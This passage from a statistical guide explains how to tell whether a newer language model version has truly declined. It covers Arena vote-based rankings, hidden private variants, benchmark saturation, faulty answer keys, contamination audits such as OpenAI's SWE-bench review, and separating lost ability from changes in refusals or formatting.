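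Arena's overlap rule is thus too strict for one planned comparison and often too lenient for a whole ranking. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) avoid the problem by ranking one model above another only if the interval for the difference between them excludes zero. Both methods can also widen these intervals so that all of them hold at once.

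### Why the score of an unchanged model moves

Unlike a benchmark score, a Bradley–Terry score has meaning only relative to other scores from the same fit. The example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* uses the same released votes as Neuhof and Benjamini, but they kept only models with more than 2,000 battles. The eight models that appear near the top of both results all score two to three points higher in the smaller pool, while the gaps between them change by little more than one point. The difference between an old version's score recorded last year and a new version's score today may therefore reflect a shift of the whole scale.

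Gaps between scores can also change because a model may do better against some opponents than its score predicts. Suppose a model beats older models easily but does badly against newer ones. As newer models join the site and make up more of the model's battles, its score falls even though its answers haven't changed.

Voters and prompts change too. On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that start partway through ordinary one-model chats. It had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two random models since March. According to the changelog, these battles involve longer and harder requests, with more coding. Arena also found that voters in them favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with, so it added terms to the fit to correct for both biases. It then spent a month phasing in the votes cast from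 March to May, and warned that the scores of models active in that period might shift slightly.

The new battles also contain no ties, because Arena discards battles in which the user skips the vote. A larger share of decisive votes should widen the gaps between models a little, for the reason given above. A model that fell by a few points between April and June 2026 may therefore have fallen because Arena's voters, questions and method of counting votes changed.

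Arena often makes smaller changes. In September 2025, it removed votes from people with anomalous voting patterns. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Fable 5's scores on four of its other rankings, including coding and search, using only votes cast since 1 July. It gave no reason in the changelog. Fable 5's June and August scores on those four rankings are therefore based on two separate sets of votes.

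Style control is another setting to check. People tend to prefer certain styles, such as longer or more heavily formatted answers, so Arena adds measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model. The predicted result then depends on the gap in scores plus a correction for the difference in style. Suppose that, between equally good models, the longer answer wins 55% of the time. A new version that is just as good but writes shorter answers would lose 35 points without style control and none with it.

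Style control can also remove part of a real advantage, if some long answers win because they are more complete. In August 2025 Arena turned it off by default for its search ranking, after finding that style affects votes differently there. To compare two versions, a reader should take both scores from the same ranking on the same day, with the same settings for style and ties, and check whether any difference remains with style control both on and off.

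### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove to change a ranking. Because trying every combination would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and fitted the scores again to confirm the result.

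In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes (0.003%) was enough to change the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Upsets like these have an unusually large effect because the fitted scores make them so unlikely. Removing three votes changed the top five. Other rankings needed more:

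| Ranking | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so the leader may be further ahead. Neither human-judged nor AI-judged rankings were consistently more sensitive to the removal of votes.

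The result shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing one upset changes the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, while the standard error is about 5 points. A confidence interval for the difference would already have shown that their order was unreliable.

The percentage of votes that must be removed to change a ranking is a poor measure of random error, because the procedure deliberately picks the most damaging votes. Suppose one version beats another in 50.3% of a million votes. Removing about 0.6% of the votes, all of them wins for the leader, would reverse the order. Yet the lead is about six standard errors, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Huang and colleagues count the tennis ranking as robust because changing its leader requires removing more than 1% of the matches, but that is only six matches. In a simple contest between two players,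 a lead of six after 278 matches would be about a third of a standard error, which chance could easily explain.

The method is still useful for finding votes worth checking. If a new version's apparent decline depends on a handful of losses to very weak models, a tester can read those answers to see whether the model failed, the server returned an error, or the voter clicked the wrong button.

### Private variants and the score at launch

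Publishing only the best of many private versions inflates a score, just as publishing the best of several runs does. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few developers could do this on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they didn't like. It identifies 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The version presented at the NeurIPS conference adds that Arena gave proprietary models more battles than open models and removed fewer proprietary models. The paper argues that this gave developers of proprietary models far more data on what voters like.

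Arena replied that its rules had allowed private testing since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It also disputed several of the criticism's numbers. It said that open models made up 40.9% of its ranking, and that the 8.8% figure left out models such as Llama and Gemma. It said that the claimed boost of 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation. Arena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

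Arena's figure is plausible. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants will on average score 2.2 standard errors too high, or 14 points. With 27 variants, the average error is about 13 points, or 22 if each variant gets only 1,000 votes. If the variants really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, and Arena is right that helping developers find their best model is a legitimate use of the site.

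The two sides also disagreed about a case in which the critics submitted the same checkpoint twice and received scores of 1069 and 1054. Arena answered that the intervals, roughly ±27 and ±20, overlap. Overlap alone is a weak argument, but the conclusion holds here because the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about ±34, so chance could easily produce it. The data can't rule out a large difference either, which makes the example a poor test.

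A difference of 11 or 14 points is large enough to produce a false decline at launch if only the old version was the best of many variants. The old version's score should also fall after release, as new votes dilute the luck in the original score. If Arena adds 3,000 new votes to 3,000 from before the release, that luck counts for half as much. Users who see the score fall may think the developer has quietly made the model worse.

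*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden variants there can be before a published lead stops being convincing. The number depends on how alike the variants are, since near-copies share most of their random error. In the paper's scenarios, 27 related variants inflate a score as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The paper applies the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark scores. The top model led by 2.6 standard errors, which would still be convincing if it was the best of about 17 moderately similar variants, but not if it was the best of 27. Hidden variants hardly mattered for most of the ranking, because 391 of 394 leads over the next model were too small to be significant even without accounting for them.

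The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) allow developers to test several variants before a release. Developers can withdraw an unreleased model from testing, but not a public one. When a privately tested model becomes public, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. The rules don't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried, so readers may not have the number they need for Yang and Chen's calculation. They can at least wait until Arena removes the preliminary label before comparing a new version with an old one.

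### Losing first place

Losing the top spot on a leaderboard doesn't necessarily mean that a model's developer has fallen behind, because the model in first place may not be the best. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, simulated rankings using data modelled on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard and new sets of prompts. Depending on the task, the winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time.

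The top-ranked model's score tends to overstate its ability, because a model usually ranks first partly through luck. Its confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated as if the model had been picked before the scores were known. Suppose 20 models are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points. The winner will on average score 5.6 points above its true level, and about 40% of the time its whole 95% interval will lie above that level.

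*The Leaderboard Lottery* proposes reporting a set of models that contains the best one with 95% confidence. The method repeatedly resamples the prompts, compares every model with the best one, and drops only those that are clearly worse. On six tasks, these sets contained 8 to 35 models. First place was similarly unstable in a simulated version of Chatbot Arena.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier, because the tester knows which two models to compare before seeing the scores and needs only a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. A fall from first to fourth place isn't evidence of a decline, because three better models may have entered the ranking in the meantime.

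### What votes can show about ability

A well-measured drop on Arena means that voters liked the new version's answers less on the requests they happened to make. The cause can be lost ability, a change in length or tone, or more refusals. The Llama 4 models show how large the effect of tuning for voters can be. In Neuhof and Benjamini's table, the experimental Maverick scored 1070 and the version Meta released to the public scored 939. That gap of about 130 points corresponds to a 68% win rate for the experimental model. Meta had customised that model to appeal to human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Someone who took it for the predecessor of the public release would have seen what looked like a large regression. We can't tell from the votes how much of the gap, if any, was a difference in ability.

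Vote-based and test-based rankings also disagree about current models. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index. But on Arena's text ranking in November, no OpenAI model scored above 1485, which was 17 points below Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined that ranking in February, was one point above both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Arena describes the ranking as a measure of everyday chat, and many everyday requests may be too easy to separate these models.

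For the same reason, a real decline may not show in the overall score. Arena classes 5.5% of its prompts as expert level. Suppose a new version loses 60% of its battles with the old one on those prompts, which is a 70-point drop in score, and wins half of the rest. Its overall win rate would be 49.5%, and its overall score would fall by less than 4 points, within the margin of error for most new models. Even if it lost every battle on expert prompts, its overall score would fall by only 19 points. A small improvement in style could offset either drop.

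Arena's separate rankings for expert prompts, coding and other subjects are therefore better for detecting a decline, though they have fewer votes. A model with 20,000 votes would have about 1,100 on expert prompts, with a margin of error of about 20 points. If the newer version scores below the older one by more than that, the next step is to collect prompts of the same kind that have checkable answers, run both versions on them, and count how often each is right.

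## Checking whether the benchmark can still show a decline

Questions with checkable answers reveal a loss of ability only if some are hard enough to separate the two versions and neither version learned the answers in training. A tester should check both conditions before trusting a lower or unchanged score.

### Why a high score can hide a loss

Epoch AI compares models using a framework in which a model's benchmark score follows an S-curve as its ability grows. The score stays near zero, or at the level of guessing, while the questions are far too hard. It climbs quickly once the model's ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, then levels off near 100%. Two models of very different ability can therefore both score close to 100%.

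The table shows how much the same loss of ability lowers the scores of four models with different starting scores. The drops are calculated with the logistic curve, the most common formula for an S-curve. The last column gives each drop divided by its standard error on 500 questions, estimated using Wang's rule for paired comparisons.

| Old score (%) | New score (%) | Drop (points) | Drop in standard errors |
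|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 5.5 |
| 80 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 90 | 84.5 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 98 | 96.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

When a model scores near a benchmark's maximum, the same loss of ability lowers its score by less. The noise in the score also shrinks, but not as fast, so a loss that would be obvious in a model scoring 50% is hard to detect in one scoring 98%.

A decline that affects only hard tasks can be even less visible. If 490 of the 500 questions are easy for both versions, a new version that can no longer answer any of the ten hard ones loses at most two percentage points. A saturated benchmark still shows a large decline, since a fall from 98% to 80% would stand out on almost any test.

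### When wrong answer keys decide the order

Suppose 20 (4%) of the 500 questions on a benchmark have a wrong answer key. A model that answered every question correctly would score 480, or 96%. The old version's answers match the key on 475 questions (95.0%) and the new version's on 472 (94.4%).

A difference of three questions can't be statistically significant. If the new version missed three questions that the old one got right, and gained none, the one-sided McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125. Adding equal numbers of gains and losses would raise it.

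The faulty questions could also account for the whole difference. If the old version happened to match six of the wrong answer keys and the new version only one, then the old version answered 469 of the 480 sound questions correctly and the new version answered 471, which would make the new version slightly better.

To find out, the tester only has to check those of the 500 questions on which at least one version failed to match the key. Where both versions match it, they gave the same answer, so correcting the key changes both scores equally. Suppose 33 questions need checking, made up of 8 losses, 5 gains and 20 that both versions missed. If six of the losses and one of the gains involve wrong keys, leaving those out gives 2 losses and 4 gains. The 20 shared misses need checking because one version may have given the true answer. The reviewers shouldn't know which version gave which answer,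 and they should check both versions' failures, because checking only the new version's would favour it.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are close for another reason, such as a weakness current models share, it calls the benchmark stagnated. In that case, a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

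They measure saturation with an index that runs from 0 to 1:

index = e^(−(gap / standard error)²)

The gap is the difference between the first and fifth models' scores, and the standard error is for that difference. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a saturation score of 0.7 or more, which the team counts as high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

These counts depend heavily on how the team calculates the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, it treats a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth scores 93%. The team's method treats the benchmark as having 22 questions and gives it an index of 0.92, or very high saturation, while counting all 500 gives 0.17, or low saturation. Switching between the two methods hardly changes the order of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the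 same one of the study's five categories. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the figures suggest that many benchmarks saturate within two years of release. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which is smaller when there are more questions. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping the questions private made no difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few for a firm conclusion.

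The index describes the top five models, so a benchmark with a high value may still work for comparing two weaker models. For example, two versions of a small model that score around 60% have plenty of room to differ.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). OpenAI had already called the tier saturated when it launched Astra. Epoch was counting every model's attempts together, and no single model had solved every problem in one run. Astra's own score was 97.6%.

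Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* has 43 problems but bases its scores on the 41 private ones, so each is worth 2.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83% corresponds to 34 problems, Claude Fable 5's 90.2% to 37 and Astra's 97.6% to 40. A successor to Astra can gain only one problem. With one run of each version, the successor would have to lose at least five problems, even if it gained none, for a one-sided exact test to show a significant decline. That would mean a score of 85% or less, so the successor could fall to Fable 5's level without the test detecting a decline.

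Errors in the problems also made earlier scores hard to interpret. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems had errors. By May 2026, a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In June, Epoch released a revised version that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the benchmark. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7.

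量子位 reports that the review began after OpenAI noticed more errors than it expected. Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians then checked each one. Errors are easy to overlook while no model can solve the problems, because nobody is surprised when a model's answer differs from the key. As models improve, a different answer becomes better evidence that the key is wrong.

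### Signs of saturation

Four signs suggest that a benchmark is too easy or too worn out for a particular pair of versions:

- The scores of several strong models lie within each other's margins of error, close to the maximum.
- Both versions give consistently right or consistently wrong answers to most questions. This was true of more than half the questions in both of Cacioli's comparisons.
- Models from different companies miss the same few questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a question from the school mathematics test GSM8K that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly gets wrong. It works as a trick question, and people get it wrong too.
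- The developer has stopped reporting the benchmark. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found that model families change their benchmarks from one version to the next, partly because old ones saturate.

Dropping an old benchmark can also hide a decline, so it is worth running it on both versions of the model before accepting that it has become useless.

### Harder questions and common scales

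The simplest remedy is to compare the versions only on the benchmark's hardest questions. Choosing the questions that the old version got wrong would bias the comparison, because the old version's score on them starts at zero and the new version's can't be lower. This effect is strong in Cacioli's data. Among questions that Llama 3 got right at most twice in ten tries, Llama 3.1 was reliably better on 163 and reliably worse on none. It was reliably worse on 105 of the questions that Llama 3 got right at least eight times, and better on none. It is fairer to select hard questions using human ratings of difficulty or the results of unrelated models.

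An item response model, a method from educational testing, uses all the questions but takes their difficulty into account. In a common form,

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This resembles the Bradley–Terry formula, with the question in place of one of the two opponents. The slope measures how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The statistical information a question provides about a model's ability is slope² × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. If two questions have the same slope, one that a model gets right half the time is about 13 times as informative as one it gets right 98% of the time.

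Estimating each question's difficulty and slope requires results from many models. A negative slope means that stronger models do worse on the question, which is often a sign that the answer key is wrong. The usual version of the method assumes a single ability, so it would poorly describe a model that had improved in law but declined in physics.

Linked scales apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch AI fits one capability number to each of about 200 models, and a difficulty and a slope to each of about 40 benchmarks. Two models' scores can then be compared even if the models were tested on different benchmarks, and saturated benchmarks have little influence on the gap between strong models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on the resulting index and Sol 162.

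The linked scale is too imprecise to show small declines. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, which scored 147.1. A model's overall score may also not show a weakness in one field. Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). If a developer has trained a model for particular benchmarks, its score on the linked scale will also be too high.

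Epoch AI argues that new reasoning tests must give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and problems that human experts can solve. Its own *FrontierMath Erdős* gives up solvable problems, using 68 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and may spend $300 per problem.

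A much harder test can fail to show a decline because models solve too few of its questions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the other four models solved none. Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 were among those four, so the result can't show whether the newer one is better or worse.

Epoch AI suggests that if a later model fails a problem that an earlier one solved, the later model is presumably weaker. This evidence is stronger when the earlier model solved the problem reliably. In further attempts with larger budgets and varying setups, Astra solved three more problems at least once. Across all attempts, it solved problem 74 in six out of six, but problems 548 and 571 in only one out of three each. A successor that failed problem 548 once would have done no worse than Astra usually does.

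### Separating contamination from a decline

Even when a benchmark has plenty of hard questions, contamination can create a false decline if only the old version was trained on them, or hide a real one if only the new version was.

A tester can separate these cases by giving both versions a second test with fresh questions that neither has seen. Suppose these are the results:

| | Old version (%) | New version (%) | Change (points) |
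|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 90 | 87 | −3 |
| Fresh test | 78 | 82 | +4 |
| Public minus fresh | 12 | 5 | −7 |

The new version scores three points lower than the old one on the public test, but four points higher on questions that neither version could have memorised. The gap between the two tests has narrowed from 12 points to 5, which suggests that the old version benefited more from earlier exposure to the public questions. The change in the gap, 7 points here, is called the double difference.

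The calculation assumes that, without contamination, the difference in difficulty between the fresh test and the public test would be the same for both versions. If the fresh test is 5 points harder for both, that difference cancels out. But if it contains more questions about recent software, and only the new version was trained on that software, the gap can narrow without any contamination.

The S-curve complicates the assumption, because a fixed difference in difficulty produces a smaller score gap near 100%. If the old version scores 90% on the public test and 78% on the fresh one, then on the logistic curve a new version that scores 82% on the fresh test should score 92% on the public one. The new version's actual public score of 87% is therefore 5 points lower than expected, instead of the 7 that simple subtraction gives.

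The double difference also includes the noise from both comparisons. If each test has 500 questions and each version answers them once, Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the change on the public test and 1.8 for the change on the fresh test. The standard error of the double difference is then about 2.3 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 2.5 to 11.5 points. The four-point gain on the fresh test is 2.2 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that the new version has improved.

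In the opposite case, the public score rises from 85% to 88% while the fresh score falls from 80% to 75%. A developer who looked only at the public test would conclude that the model had improved. Even if both versions have memorised the public questions equally well, the public test will understate a decline, because a model can still reproduce memorised answers to questions it can no longer solve. The gap between the public and fresh scores then widens even though the new version is no more contaminated than the old one.

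A gap for a single model is much harder to interpret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it, so Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI had with those whose solutions it didn't. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems with available solutions and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4 the gap was reversed, and the model solved 25% of the 28 problems available to OpenAI and 55% of the 20 that Epoch held out.

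Neither difference is statistically significant. Even the 30-point gap on Tier 4 has a p-value of 0.07 in an exact test, because there are so few problems. The held-out problems may also have been harder in one case and easier in the other. Testing a second model on the same two sets would cancel that difference. Also, access to solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on them.

### Four ways to look for contamination

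Each common method can raise a false alarm or miss real contamination:

| Method and sign of contamination | Cause of a false alarm | Cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| New questions written to match the old ones: the model does worse on them | The new questions are harder | The new questions are easier, which offsets the effect of memory |
| Questions dated after training ended: the score falls after that date | Later questions are harder or concern newer subjects | A later question reuses an old one, or the stated date is wrong |
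| Altered questions, with new names, numbers or wording: the score falls | The change makes the question harder or breaks it | The model learned the method of solution and applies it to the new numbers |
| Memorisation probes: the model recites text that the tester didn't supply | The text is easy to guess, or the probe gives it away | The model uses knowledge that it can't recite |

The best-known set of matched questions is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI wrote in 2024 to resemble GSM8K. They checked the match partly by comparing people's scores on both sets. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new questions, while the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both. Those results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method still works for any benchmark whose style and difficulty people can reproduce.

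A tester who selects questions by date to compare two versions needs questions newer than both versions' training data. The new version's data usually end later, so they may include a question that was too recent to be in the old version's data. Epoch AI plans to handle this on the Erdős benchmark by dropping every problem solved before a model's training data end and comparing all models on the rest.

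Altered questions are easy to produce, but the software that produces them needs checking. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue that implementation details can create an audit's conclusion without leaving any trace in the reported numbers. They demonstrate five classes of such failure in their own audit, which used safety benchmarks and open models. For instance, a script that shuffled the answer options without updating the answer key would make any model look as if it had memorised the original test. Testing the altered questions on people, or on a model that can't have seen the originals, would reveal this kind of fault.

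A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answers as the benchmark's answer key may have learned them from the benchmark. Before concluding this, the tester has to rule out natural mistakes that the model and the key's author could have made independently.

### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that faulty marking and contamination can both affect the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real bug in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some tests check that the bug is fixed, and others check that nothing else has broken.

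OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark so that bad ones could be removed. By February 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

It picked the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

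| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that demand details of one particular solution | 49 | The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentions |
| Tests of features that the description doesn't ask for | 26 | The tests cover three faults in a mathematical function, but the description covers only one |
| Other problems | 7 | |

The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The share of bad tasks among the other 362 is probably much lower, because o3 solved those consistently. But OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so its audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong solutions.

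The first sign of contamination came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. To pass one of them, a solution needed a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software and guessed that hidden tests would check for it.

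Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. A successor with the same programming ability but no memory of the projects' histories could fail all of them and appear to have got worse by that much. This is an upper limit, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well.

OpenAI then tested whether GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised solutions. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests. GPT-5 could then question the target model for up to 15 turns, changing its approach between them. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the target had produced. Where the evidence of memorisation seemed strong, a further judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

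All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini produced the description, the corrected code and the exact line numbers from a task's identification number alone. Claude named the file and function that a repair had changed and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2's example is a little weaker, because the prompt included a phrase that described most of the fix. But the model also added a second condition about missing passwords, which was in the original repair but not in the phrase.

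This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the solutions. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how many solutions each model had memorized, and a model that memorized a repair might have found it anyway. OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. A double difference with newly written repair tasks would test that claim more directly and measure the effect.

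### The replacement had faults of its own

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The same kind of probe had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents examined each one in its software environment, and a researcher made the final judgement. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and no longer recommends it.

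If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones are worth only about 70 points, so a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least 10 points from broken tasks. Some of these have tests that accept incomplete repairs, which was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of all tasks in the benchmark. A model can also pass a broken task by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original repair.

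These faults can make a new version look worse than it is or hide a decline. Overly strict tests can reject correct repairs because they differ from the original ones, while weak tests can pass a new version that has begun to leave repairs unfinished.

Audits like this one are becoming cheaper because AI agents can do much of the checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that examines each task individually for hidden dependencies on the test machine, gaps in the instructions and marking that is too limited. Testers who use such a system should choose agents that aren't based on either version being compared, since a model may share its successor's mistakes.

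A tester who has a list of the broken tasks can compare the two versions again on the rest. Leaving out the 249 that the engineers identified would reduce SWE-bench Pro to 482 tasks. If 10% of the results flip between versions, this would raise the smallest decline that a one-sided test can reliably detect from 2.9 points to 3.6. A decline that remains on the sound tasks is much better evidence of lost ability than one that appears only on the full set.

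## Separating lost ability from changed behaviour

When the new version gets a sound question wrong that the old one got right, it may still be able to answer it. It may have refused, hedged, stopped early, spent less effort, or answered in a form that the marking program rejects. A benchmark usually counts all of these as failures, just like wrong reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on FrontierCode's main set of tasks at medium effort, its best setting. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 53.5% at a higher setting. The benchmark fails any solution that changes a file outside the task, even if the change is correct. Fable 5.1 passed more of the correctness checks as effort rose, but at high effort it also made more small, unrequested edits, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file. Telling it to be brief reduced these edits, but Anthropic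 doesn't give the score with that instruction, so it's unclear whether they explain the whole gap.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known argument about ability and behaviour began when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In one test, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) and told them to think step by step. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Some headlines said that ChatGPT was getting stupider.

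All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite" (not prime). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that its default answer had changed and that neither version could test whether a number was prime.

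Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test, a change that AI as Normal Technology describes as a response to the criticism. These are GPT-4's results in the final version of the paper:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Primes labelled correctly | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites labelled correctly | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Average length of answer (characters) | 638 | 4 |

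The June score is about what guessing would give, but the March score is well above it, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. A model that called a number composite only when it was even or ended in 5 would score about 84% on the first test but get every composite in the second wrong. The March version may therefore have been able to do little more than check the last digit. In one published example, it divided 4,323 by 3, got 1,441, and wrongly reported a remainder.

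The June version had also stopped writing out its steps. Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a much smaller drop. The effect was clearer on a second task, counting "happy" numbers. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1.) GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. So most of the decline came from the June version not following the instruction. These results don't show whether it could still have worked through the steps if another prompt had made it write them down.

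GPT-4's lower score on the programming test had a simpler cause, a change in formatting. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems and submitted each answer unedited to an online judge, which ran the code against its tests. The pass rate fell from 52% for the earlier version to 10% for the June version, which had put formatting marks around its code. Chat windows use these marks for display, but they stop a program from running. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. That rise is only about 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, so it is weak evidence of improvement, but it rules out the collapse that the raw scores suggest. Chen and colleagues still count the formatting as a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt had asked for code only.

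The drop was even larger when the researchers asked for "yes or no" in square brackets. They counted 99.5% of GPT-4's answers as following the instruction in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version used the brackets but consistently capitalised "Yes" and "No".

### Labelling the flips

A tester can catch such problems by reading the answers before interpreting the score. The two-by-two table from a paired comparison shows which questions went from right to wrong (losses) or from wrong to right (gains). If there are a few dozen, the tester can read them all. If there are many hundreds, a random sample of 100 losses and 100 gains is enough to estimate the share of each kind of failure to within about 10 percentage points. As with checks of the answer key, the reader shouldn't know which version wrote which answer.

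| Label | What the reader finds | What to try next | What a recovery implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reasoning | A complete answer with a mistake in it | Several samples at the same settings, then more effort | The first failure was partly chance, or the version needs more effort than its default |
| Refusal | The model declines, or hedges without answering | A neutral rewording of the same task | The version has the ability but declines the original wording |
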